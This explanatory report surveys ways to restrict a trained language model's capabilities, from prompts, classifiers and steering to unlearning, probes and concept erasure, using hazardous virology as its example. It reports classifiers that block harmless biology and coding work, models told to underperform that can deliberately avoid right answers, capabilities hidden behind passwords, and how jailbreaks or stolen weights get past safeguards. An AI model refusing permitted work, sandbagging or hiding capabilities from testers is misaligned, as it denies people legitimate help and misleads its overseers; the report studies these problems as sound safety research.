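# Limits on restricting what a trained neural network can do without retraining it

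## Trained networks and the ways to restrict them

A large language model learns all its abilities in one long training process and stores them in a single set of numbers. Nothing in that set shows which numbers the model uses to explain cell division and which it uses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Developers often want to offer the first ability and withhold the second, but training a separate model from scratch for each group of users would cost far too much. Researchers therefore look for ways to restrict an existing network. Their methods range from adding an instruction before the user's question to changing the stored numbers.

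This report uses the example of a model that should help with general biology but not with hazardous virology. Hazardous virology is the target capability, the one the developer wants to restrict. The retained capabilities are everything else the model can do, from high-school genetics to tax law. Utility is the model's measured performance on the retained capabilities, and collateral damage is the utility lost because of a restriction. The example is deliberately difficult because the two kinds of biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists have to make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent.

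### What the network consists of

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies them by matrices, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

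The entries of the matrices are the weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The vectors moving through the layers are the activations, which differ for every input. The vector that a layer computes for an input is a representation of that input. A question about influenza and a question about medieval law go through the same weights but produce different activations. A developer can interfere with either the weights or the activations.

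Training sets the weights. The process starts from random values, runs text through the network and computes a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted each next token. For a text of N tokens the usual loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

so a confident wrong guess costs a lot and a confident right guess almost nothing. An algorithm works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats this many times over. Perplexity is the same quantity on a friendlier scale, e raised to the power L. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers like perplexity as a quick check for collateral damage: if it rises on ordinary text after a restriction,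 the restriction has hurt more than its target. The check is a coarse one. An average over millions of tokens can stay flat while some narrow skill disappears.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest training run, now over trillions of tokens of general text, and it gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as polite refusals to questions about enhancing viruses. Developers use fine-tuning to restrict models, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo the restriction.

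### Where a restriction can act

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts restrictions by the stage at which they apply: the training data, the learning process, or the system around the finished model. The training data for an existing network are already fixed, so it is more useful to sort restrictions by depth, meaning how far into the network's calculation the developer intervenes.

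The shallowest place to restrict a network is the prompt. The developer puts text in front of the user's request, such as an instruction to decline questions about making viruses more transmissible. This changes only the input, so the developer can lift the restriction for a vetted virologist by leaving the text out. A prompt can still have a strong effect, because its tokens pass through every layer and shift the activations there. The blogger Goedecke argues that for most basic purposes, prompting works better than manipulating the activations directly.

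A filter is a classifier, usually a smaller network, that reads the request or the model's answer and decides whether to let it pass, block it or send it elsewhere. The main model does not change, and the operator can turn the filter on or off for each customer. The standing objection to output filters, from *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026), is that they act after the model has done the full computation, so someone who samples often enough may get an answer that the filter misses.

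Steering changes the activations inside the network. While the model runs, the developer replaces the activations h at some layer with h + αv, where the vector v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. The weights do not change, so the operator can restore the original behaviour for any request by leaving out the vector.

A developer can also limit the computation itself. Rauba and colleagues propose a privilege level, a setting that fixes how much of each selected weight matrix can be used to answer a given request. A low setting reduces the calculations the model can perform, and a high one restores them. Here too, the operator can choose a different level for each user, and the full weights stay on the server.

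The lowest-level restrictions change the model's weights. Fine-tuning, unlearning (training a model to lose what it learned from certain data) and direct editing all overwrite some of the weights, so the restriction can't simply be turned off afterward. To give a vetted virologist access to the restricted capability, the developer has to keep a second copy of the model, or store the change as a separate patch that the server can apply or leave off. If the developer keeps copies, four domains that can each be restricted or not require sixteen versions of the model to cover every combination.

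Convenient restrictions therefore tend not to be deep ones. If an operator can quickly lift a limit for one user, the capability must still be somewhere in the system, and the limit is only as reliable as the control over who can lift it. A restriction made by changing the weights doesn't need that control, but it gives the developer less flexibility. Whether the change removed the capability or only hid it is a separate and harder question.

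### What "without retraining" covers

"Without retraining" means without a new pre-training run, but the restrictions themselves may still need training or other preparation. A steering vector usually comes from running sample texts through the model, and a classifier needs training of its own. When Anthropic wanted its biology filter to let more harmless questions through, it rewrote the rules behind the classifier, produced new training data from them and trained the classifier again.

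Claims to avoid retraining need closer checking when a method changes the main model's own weights. The method of Rauba and colleagues includes a round of fine-tuning, although their paper's abstract describes the problem as enforcing access "without retraining or deploying multiple models". They replace selected weight matrices with products of two thinner matrices, so that a server can use more or less of each product, and then train the thinner matrices. They need this training because simply cutting down the original matrices makes the model fragile at low settings. In one set of experiments, the fine-tuning used about a billion tokens of general text.

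The adaptation takes very little training compared with pre-training, and afterwards the operator can raise or lower the privilege level without changing the weights again. The claim that no retraining is needed is therefore fair for deployment, but misleading about how the model is prepared. Because of the adaptation, the model at the highest privilege setting also differs slightly from the developer's original. Any comparison of utility should use that original as its baseline.

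Filtering hazardous texts out of the training data requires a new training run for every version of the model, so it does not count as restricting a network without retraining it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* makes this complaint about filtering and describes experiments with networks trained from the start to have removable parts. These experiments have so far been done outside the company's production models.

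### How deployed systems vary access

Rauba and colleagues observe that large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give every user a base model with the same weights. Any differences in access between users mostly lie outside the network.

In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model under two names, in a post titled *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations, at first ones that defend software infrastructure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical safety document for the pair, confirms that both have the same weights. The restriction consists of classifiers that scan for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or from people trying to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the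 older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback. According to Anthropic, under 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

Because the safeguards are separate, the company can also remove some and keep others. Its planned programme for biomedical researchers would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers and leave the cybersecurity ones in place.

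This case is close to the running example and shows where filters work poorly. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones. In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 then answered most questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Some of this blocking was deliberate, because Anthropic keeps a safety margin of requests that are very probably benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. The arrangement was the same in the newer versions available by November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity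 or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted form.

The system card's benchmark scores give a rough measure of how much the safeguards impair legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Safeguards interrupted about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts and handed the rest of the task to Opus. On this test, the filters removed more than two thirds of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 80.3%. A plausible explanation is that command-line work is harder for a classifier to distinguish from hacking than ordinary bug-fixing is, and that filters mainly impair legitimate tasks that resemble what they target.

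Anthropic briefly went beyond filters. The first version of the system card announced limits, hidden from users, on how the model would answer requests about building frontier AI models. The methods it listed included "prompt modification" and "steering vectors", according to the passage reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly that they could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, and within 48 hours Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with the visible fallback.

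The retreat was a response to anger about secrecy and the exclusion of researchers, so it is poor evidence of whether the internal restriction worked. A later passage of the system card is more informative. Early prototypes, which altered the model's capabilities while it ran, caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic changed the design before launch, but changing a model's computation while it runs can evidently damage more than the targeted answers.

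### Query access and weight access

The strength of any of these restrictions depends on what access a person has to the model. Someone with query access can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone with weight access can read the parameters and change them, for example by fine-tuning. Goedecke writes that customers who use a model through a company's interface cannot steer it, because they can't reach its weights or activations, but they can steer an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

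Even the outer layers can hold up fairly well against an attacker who can only query the model. The attacker has to find a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past them. Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for all kinds of requests. It added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short testing period, and that preventing them completely is probably impossible.

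Most of these restrictions fail against someone who has the weights and can run the model on their own machines. They can leave out the prompt, the filter and the steering vector. They can also set the privilege level to its maximum, unless the developer released only the cut-down matrices. A thief who took the weights of Fable 5, for example, would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers, and Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities this way. Only a change to the weights themselves would still restrict someone who has them, and fine-tuning may reverse that change. Rauba and colleagues warn that capabilities suppressed by their own method may also return under clever prompting or further training.

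A result that holds against an opponent who can only query the network may therefore be worthless against one who has downloaded the weights. How much of a target capability can a developer remove from a trained network, against each kind of opponent, before the retained capabilities start to degrade too? And how much of the answer can anyone prove?

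## What counts as restricting a capability

Suppose a developer restricts a model, and it then fails a test on hazardous virology. The model may still work out the right answer but print something else, it may answer correctly when the questions are worded differently, or it may have lost the ability.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average score over many questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. A low score is consistent with either, so a capability here means the ability to perform a type of task, whether or not the model shows it when asked.

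A developer who announces that a model "can no longer do" hazardous virology could mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Behavioural separation: the model's outputs on the target tasks are no better than guessing.
2. Representational separation: nobody can read the answers from the model's activations either.
3. Unreachability: at the current setting, no input makes the network carry out the computation that leads to the answer.
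4. Removal: bringing the capability back costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.

A capability is suppressed when it no longer appears in the model's outputs but someone can still recover it from the model. The first two terms come from *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026), which also defines them exactly.

### When the output is wrong

Even an unrestricted model can fail to produce something it has learned. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models definitions and asked for the matching word. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet it picked the right word out of four options, in every order the researchers tried, and it produced the word in all 20 samples once they told it that the word begins with u. Across all the English words that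 the models had persistently failed to name, giving the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. The experiment couldn't rule out that the models built some of these words from the clue and the definition instead of retrieving them. Still, a tester who relied only on the 21 wrong answers would have underestimated what the model could do.

Behavioural separation makes only the modest claim that such a test supports. Let D be a set of test questions on the target capability, α the score that guessing would give, and ε a tolerance. The claim holds if

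accuracy of the model on D ≤ α + ε.

On a test with four options, α is 25%, so with a tolerance of 5 points the model passes at 30% or below. The accuracy is an average over questions the tester chose in advance, and it is much harder to guarantee anything about the worst question. The result also depends heavily on which questions are chosen. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested models after unlearning and found that multi-hop questions, which approach a fact through other facts, often recovered more of the supposedly lost knowledge than direct questions did.

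### Reading the answer from the activations

For the stronger claim, the tester takes the representation that the network has computed at the moment it is about to answer, and trains probes on it. A probe is a small classifier, here one that tries to read off the correct option. Let P be the class of probes the tester allows, for example all linear ones. Representational separation holds, with tolerance δ, if

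accuracy of the best probe in P on D ≤ α + δ.

This implies behavioural separation if P includes the model's readout, the last step, which turns the representation into an answer as a probe does. No probe in P scores above α + δ, so the readout doesn't either, and its score is the model's accuracy. If a tester puts linear probes on a middle layer, P doesn't include everything the later layers do, and the probes may fail even though the model answers well.

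A lower score doesn't imply that a model has lost a capability. Suppose a model answers 650 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and its answer letters are then scrambled after it has finished computing, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A. All 650 right answers are now wrong. If the 350 wrong answers were spread evenly over the incorrect options, a third of them, about 117, become right. The model's score drops from 65% to about 12%. With a fresh random scramble for each question, it would be 25%, the same as guessing.

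Both versions pass the behavioural test even with zero tolerance, although nothing inside the network has changed. Vanagas and colleagues used a scrambled model of this kind as a reference case. The small model they built it on answered about 65% of their held-out biology questions before any restriction, and a probe that copies the original readout still scores 65%.

They call the distance between the two claims the masking gap:

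masking gap = δ* − ε*,

where δ* and ε* are the smallest tolerances at which representational and behavioural separation hold. In the scrambled model ε* is zero and δ* is 40 points, so the gap is 40 points. A perfect output filter would leave a gap of the same size, since it hides the answer and leaves the knowledge alone. If a restriction takes away the knowledge along with the answer, the gap should be near zero, and Vanagas and colleagues report small gaps for their own restricted models.

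Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that ordinary unlearning, without any scrambling, could create a gap between what a model's representation contains and what its output reveals. A model's readout multiplies the final representation by a matrix to give every possible token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the output. Suppose a sensitive fact shifts the representation along some direction v. If the matrix responds to v by adding the same amount to every score, the output stays the same, but the fact can still be read from the representation.

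Let s measure how unevenly the scores respond to v, and let μ be the average shift that each possible fact causes along v. Assume that the noise along v is Gaussian, with variance σ², and independent of the fact. Then

information about the fact in the output, given the prompt ≤ s² · Var(μ),

information about the fact in the representation ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/σ²),

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ varies. Since s appears only in the first bound, training can bring the leak in the output down to zero by changing the readout alone.

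The theorem shows only that this can happen, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found in experiments that it often does. They trained small decoders to produce answers from the activations at each layer of models that had gone through unlearning. When asked what year a presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party, one model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, a few layers before the end, gave the correct year, 2005.

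### Scores below chance and probes that fail

The first scrambled model scored 12% where guessing would give 25%. The behavioural test counts this as a pass, but it should worry the tester, because doing so badly on purpose requires knowing which answers to avoid. On 100 four-option questions, guessing yields 10 or fewer right answers about once in 7,000 tries.

Psychologists have long used this reasoning to detect feigned illness. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that people with a real impairment score around chance, while people who fake one tend to avoid the correct answers and score below it. A score far below chance therefore suggests hidden knowledge. But a score at chance doesn't prove ignorance, because many fakers answer at random and the test misses them.

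Language models can also get low scores in other ways. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options. None scored below 10%, the score expected from guessing. One model chose E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of where the right answer was. On a test whose correct answers are rarely E or F, that habit alone would push a model below chance even if it knew none of the answers, so testers should vary the order of the options. When Cacioli told the models to choose the least likely answer instead, two of them scored well below chance, one of them getting 2.4% on economics questions. Those two could avoid right answers, but the general instruction to do badly hadn't made them do so.

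If an automatic search for a good restriction rewards ever lower scores, it will favour settings that make the model avoid the right answer over settings that leave the model unable to find it. Vanagas and colleagues therefore give no credit for pushing accuracy below chance.

A failed probe is weak evidence for a different reason. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader with ordinary means learns nothing. They therefore define information relative to a class V of predictors:

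usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve about Y, first without seeing X and then with it. Decrypting the messages adds nothing to the information in the classical sense, but it greatly increases the usable information. If Y is the answer to a virology question, X the model's activations and V the linear probes, then a value near zero shows that linear probes can't read the answer. A more powerful reader may still manage it.

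At least one method's apparent success has depended on the test used. RMU, an unlearning technique that pushes activations on unwanted topics towards a random direction, did well when researchers tested it with linear probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders that could write free text, and these recovered considerably more from models treated with RMU than the probes did.

The best probe in a class can also differ from the best one that somebody manages to train. On chemistry questions, the unrestricted model of Vanagas and colleagues scored 47.8%, but their linear probe on the same model reached only 34.3%. Since the model's readout is essentially linear, a better linear probe must exist that training hadn't found. For such cases they use a relative masking gap, which compares how far the model and the probe each fall from their own starting points.

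A successful probe is better evidence, but a powerful enough probe may learn the subject from its training examples instead of reading it from the network. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) treats a probe's success as a lower bound on what the activations contain, provided the tester compares it with a suitable baseline, such as the same probe trained on shuffled answers.

### From unreadable to unlearned

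Even if no probe could read the answer from a network's activations, the network might still be able to compute it. For example, a model could skip the relevant calculation unless the request contains a password. In a test without the password, representational separation would hold because the activations wouldn't contain the answer. But anyone who knows the password could still get the full capability from the same weights at the same setting.

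*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) mainly distinguishes between concealing a capability and erasing it. A capability is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and erased if none does. Some unlearning methods count as erasure under this rule, although the paper accepts that light fine-tuning can restore part of the lost capability. Erasure in this sense is closer to making a capability unreachable by prompting than to removing it, and whether a capability counts as erased depends on which prompts the tester has tried.

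The privilege levels of Rauba and colleagues offer an alternative to trying every prompt. If a server uses only part of a weight matrix, multiplying by that part gives results confined to a smaller space, whatever the user types. Their definition requires that a higher level can reproduce every computation available at a lower one. This ranks the levels but doesn't identify the level at which hazardous virology becomes impossible, and Vanagas and colleagues explicitly do not claim to map levels to capabilities. A developer still has to test whether a given level removes a particular capability.

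A capability can be unreachable without being removed, because the operator can raise the level again and the capability returns at once. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a more surprising case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is a much stronger condition than scoring at chance. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from what was left in its weights.

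How quickly a model relearns a capability is a reasonable test of whether the capability was removed, and common unlearning methods have done badly on it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other lost facts, which can't be inferred from the ones used in fine-tuning. A stricter standard, retrain equivalence, requires that the model be indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data.

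But a model may still be able to do something it never learned directly. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because such models generalise beyond their data. Similarly, a model that never saw hazardous virology might work some of it out from ordinary biology. If that model scored 35% on the four-option test, a restricted model with the same score could meet the standard for removal but still fail behavioural separation at a tolerance of 5 points. A developer who cares about outputs therefore has to test them even after thorough removal.

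### Measuring what the restriction costs

A model that produces only gibberish passes every test so far, so any claim about a restriction needs a matching claim about utility. Rauba and colleagues define utility as an expected score: draw a request from the expected workload, let the model answer, grade the answer between 0 and 1, and average. Collateral damage on a set R of retained tasks is then

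accuracy of the unrestricted model on R − accuracy of the restricted model on R.

The result depends heavily on which tasks go into R. Suppose a workload of 1,000 requests includes ten about vaccines, and the original model answers 900 correctly, including those ten. A restriction that ruins only the vaccine answers lowers utility from 90% to 89%, even though the model is now useless to a vaccine researcher.

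Vanagas and colleagues therefore restrict hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and measure two groups of retained tasks separately. The adjacent tasks are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the distant ones are philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics. If only the adjacent scores fall, the restriction has probably affected related knowledge as well. If the distant scores fall too, the model may have become worse at everything, and its low score on hazardous virology is weak evidence that the restriction affected virology in particular. They also reject any setting that raises perplexity on general text by more than 10%. Even college biology is some way from growing a live vaccine, so good scores on the adjacent tasks wouldn't show that the model could still help a working virologist.

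Small losses are hard to measure. On a subject with fifty questions, a tolerance of one percentage point is half a question, which is why Vanagas and colleagues pool several subjects. The measured loss also depends on whether the same questions were used to choose the restriction. Their biology restriction seemed to improve scores on adjacent subjects by 2.9 points on the questions used to find it, but lowered them by 1.7 points on questions they had held back. Neither figure includes any loss caused by the preparatory fine-tuning.

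### Hard limits and alignment

The purpose of a restriction determines which of the four claims a developer needs. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold "regardless of context". Their example is that a model should never give anyone detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

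Training a model to refuse doesn't meet this standard, because it mostly suppresses capabilities. Steering, they argue, can't do more than suppress them either, since it leaves the weights unchanged. They also conjecture that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from restricting capabilities, and that alignment itself reduces performance only a little. Developers usually pursue both goals in the same training, so it is hard to separate their effects on performance. The main support for the conjecture is that over-cautious models refuse harmless requests.

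One objection to restricting capabilities is that a perfectly aligned model would decline dangerous requests by itself. The reply is that a model that relies on context to judge requests can be manipulated through that context. This seems right even for a model with flawless intentions, since people can lie to a well-meaning human expert too. Another objection is that hazardous knowledge is too interwoven with everything else to remove without harming general reasoning. The reply is that making the knowledge harder to extract still stops most realistic attackers. That is a sensible aim, but it gives up a good part of the original position, because it only makes extraction more difficult instead of ruling it out.

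It is also difficult to say exactly what a hard limit covers. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim, such as making a model forget how to synthesise a toxic molecule, into a task that an algorithm can carry out. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves list the overlap between vaccine research and pathogen design as an unsolved problem. They add that a model might reassemble dangerous knowledge from harmless facts the developer left in place.

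Vanagas and colleagues object instead that a limit applied to everyone blocks vetted defenders as well as anonymous strangers, so they want access to depend on who is asking. The two positions can be reconciled. An operator could check a user's identity outside the conversation and then set a limit that nothing the user types can change. But a developer who wants this arrangement with a single set of weights can aim only to make the capability unreachable for some users, not to remove it.

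## How much information can be erased while the rest is kept

A developer usually has to impose a restriction and test the model again to learn what else the model loses. For one technique, concept erasure, the developer can partly predict this loss from theorems. Concept erasure alters a network's representations so that some attribute of the input can no longer be inferred from them. Researchers developed it mainly for fairness and privacy, for example to stop a program that sorts job applications from relying on gender, but the attribute could also be whether a question concerns hazardous virology. The theorems describe limits on how much other information the representations can keep. Because they concern information rather than what a model can do, only some of them help a developer who wants to restrict a capability.

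### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before they learn its value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has one bit of entropy. Eight equally likely outcomes have three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The conditional entropy H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A, and the mutual information is the difference that knowing A makes:

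I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A).

The mutual information between X and A is zero exactly when X and A are independent, and then no probe of any kind can use X to improve its guesses about A.

Suppose a network turns every input into one of eight equally likely representations, x1 to x8. The first four come from questions about hazardous virology and the other four from questions about harmless biology. Let X be the representation and A the topic. Then H(X) is 3 bits. Knowing the topic leaves four possibilities, so H(X|A) is 2 bits, and the representation carries 1 bit of information about the topic.

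### The price of perfect erasure

An eraser is a function, possibly with some randomness in it, that replaces X with a new representation Z. It is perfect if I(Z;A) = 0. An eraser that turns every input into the same vector is perfect but useless, so the interesting quantity is how much Z can still reveal about X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, prove that if I(Z;A) = 0, then

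I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three quantities:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

The eraser produces Z from X alone, so Z adds no information about A once X is known, and the last term is zero. Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero as well. That leaves I(Z;X|A), the information Z gives about X when the topic is already known. It can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X given the topic.

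In the example, a perfect eraser can therefore keep at most 2 of the 3 bits. In general, it must lose at least H(X) − H(X|A), which equals I(X;A), the information that the representation carried about the concept. This limit is mild, because an eraser that meets it loses only what it was supposed to remove.

To reach the limit in the example, the eraser pairs each hazardous representation with a harmless one:

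| Hazardous virology | Harmless biology | Both become |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x5 | z1 |
| x2 | x6 | z2 |
| x3 | x7 | z3 |
| x4 | x8 | z4 |

Z now has four equally likely values, so it keeps 2 bits. Someone who sees z3 knows that the original was x3 or x7 but is as uncertain about the topic as before. There are 24 ways to pair the members of the two groups, and all are equally good by this measure, even one that pairs a question about growing a virus with a question about plant roots.

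The ceiling assumes only that the eraser gets all its information about A from X. To reach it, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many representations and that each belongs to only one concept group. Every group must have the same number of representations, with the same probabilities, though possibly in a different order.

They state that the ceiling can't be reached when the groups don't match. This is true of an eraser that sends each representation to one fixed place, but a randomised eraser can reach it. Suppose there are only two hazardous representations and still four harmless ones, with both topics equally likely and each group evenly spread. The ceiling, H(X|A), is then the average of 1 bit and 2 bits, or 1.5 bits. The eraser gives each harmless representation its own value of z, and sends each hazardous one to either of two of those four values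 with equal probability, using a different pair for each. Z then has the same distribution for both topics, so it hides the topic completely while keeping the full 1.5 bits.

### Accepting some leakage

A developer who wants to keep more than H(X|A) has to accept that Z reveals something about the concept. If an eraser keeps at least u bits about X, the same identity shows that

I(Z;A) ≥ max(0, u − H(X|A)).

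Each additional bit kept beyond the ceiling leaks at least one bit of the information meant to be erased. In the example, keeping 2.5 bits leaks at least half a bit about the topic. An eraser can achieve this minimum by using the pairing and also revealing the topic for a random half of the inputs.

The least possible leakage is also at most u · I(X;A)/H(X), about 0.83 bits here. A crude eraser can match this bound by passing on X unchanged five times out of six and sending a blank otherwise. Plotted against u, the two bounds enclose a region called the erasure funnel, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues take from earlier work on privacy. A good eraser keeps leakage close to the lower bound.

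An eraser built on the pairing principle was tested first on artificial data, with 10,000 points from each group. It hid the concept whether or not the groups matched, but it kept as much of the other information as the ceiling allows only when they did.

They then tried to erase which of six religious categories an online comment concerned while keeping enough information to predict how toxic it was. What they call GPT-4 representations came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a model that summarises a whole text as a vector, here of 3,072 numbers. Their eraser left less information about religion than the five earlier methods they tested, preserved about as much of the original vectors as the nonlinear methods among those five, and barely increased the error in predicting toxicity.

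This is good evidence that the method is useful, but it can't show how close the method came to the theoretical limit. Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors of that size, so the researchers instead measured how accurately a small network could reconstruct the original vectors. They also had to estimate each group's distribution from samples, whereas the theory assumes the distributions are known.

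### Linear erasure

A more modest goal is to defeat only linear probes, and there is an exact formula for doing so. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every concept group has the same mean representation. This result holds for any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses for probes.

If all the groups share one mean, a linear probe can do no better than giving the same output for every input. This is because the probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, and with a convex loss, outputs that vary around an average have an average loss at least as high as giving that average every time. If the means differ, a probe can use the direction between them to distinguish the groups.

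LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the representations, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean of X).

The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally and independently in all directions. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two values, this removes a single direction.

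Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. BERT is an older language model from Google whose representations have 768 numbers. Afterward, linear probes for gender did no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

A nonlinear probe may still recover everything. Suppose four points in the plane are equally likely, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) hazardous and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) harmless. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every hazardous point and −1 for every harmless one, so the full bit about the topic is still there. A straight line can sort three of the four points correctly by cutting off one corner, but training a linear probe in the usual way won't produce that line, because a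 constant guess has a lower loss.

The guarantee also applies only to the data the developer used to fit the eraser. On new data the group means will differ slightly, and a linear probe may do a little better than chance.

### Stronger erasers

Methods meant to hide information from nonlinear probes have often left some of it recoverable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested several of them with nonlinear probes for gender and race. Even against the best earlier method, the probes performed 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset. The paper's method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. It works in small rounds, so the researchers could track how utility fell as leakage decreased.

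The loss of accuracy depended on the model that had produced the representations, and was larger for BERT and GPT-2 than for newer models. With representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and with profession labels to guide it, the eraser removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned to associate, and not necessarily a link in the real world. The trade-off also got worse when they made one group over-represented among the examples for one of the task's answers.

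*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the pairing idea to continuous representations, where there are infinitely many points to pair. The method uses a separate reversible transformation for each concept group to move all the groups into the same bell-shaped cloud. It repeatedly rotates the vectors and then, separately for each group, reshapes each coordinate to follow a standard bell curve. The first round centres every group, so the method mostly shifts one group onto another. This favours sensible pairings, such as a woman's biography with a similar man's, over arbitrary ones that would hide gender equally well.

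The exact version of MUtE requires a classifier that always identifies each representation's group correctly. Real groups overlap, so the classifier sometimes errs and the method applies the wrong transformation. Even so, the accuracy of nonlinear probes fell to about that of always guessing the most common group, including on a 512-dimensional version of the embeddings of online comments.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reach the same limit by a different method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to produce Z and another to reconstruct X from Z and the concept A, while penalising any dependence between Z and A. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, Z keeps exactly H(X|A). Ordinary training is not guaranteed to meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent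 of the concept, and they acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the two are entangled.

All these methods have been through the same test, erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies and then predicting the profession:

| Method | Accuracy on professions after erasure | Probes that the method brought to about chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 77.3% | Linear only |
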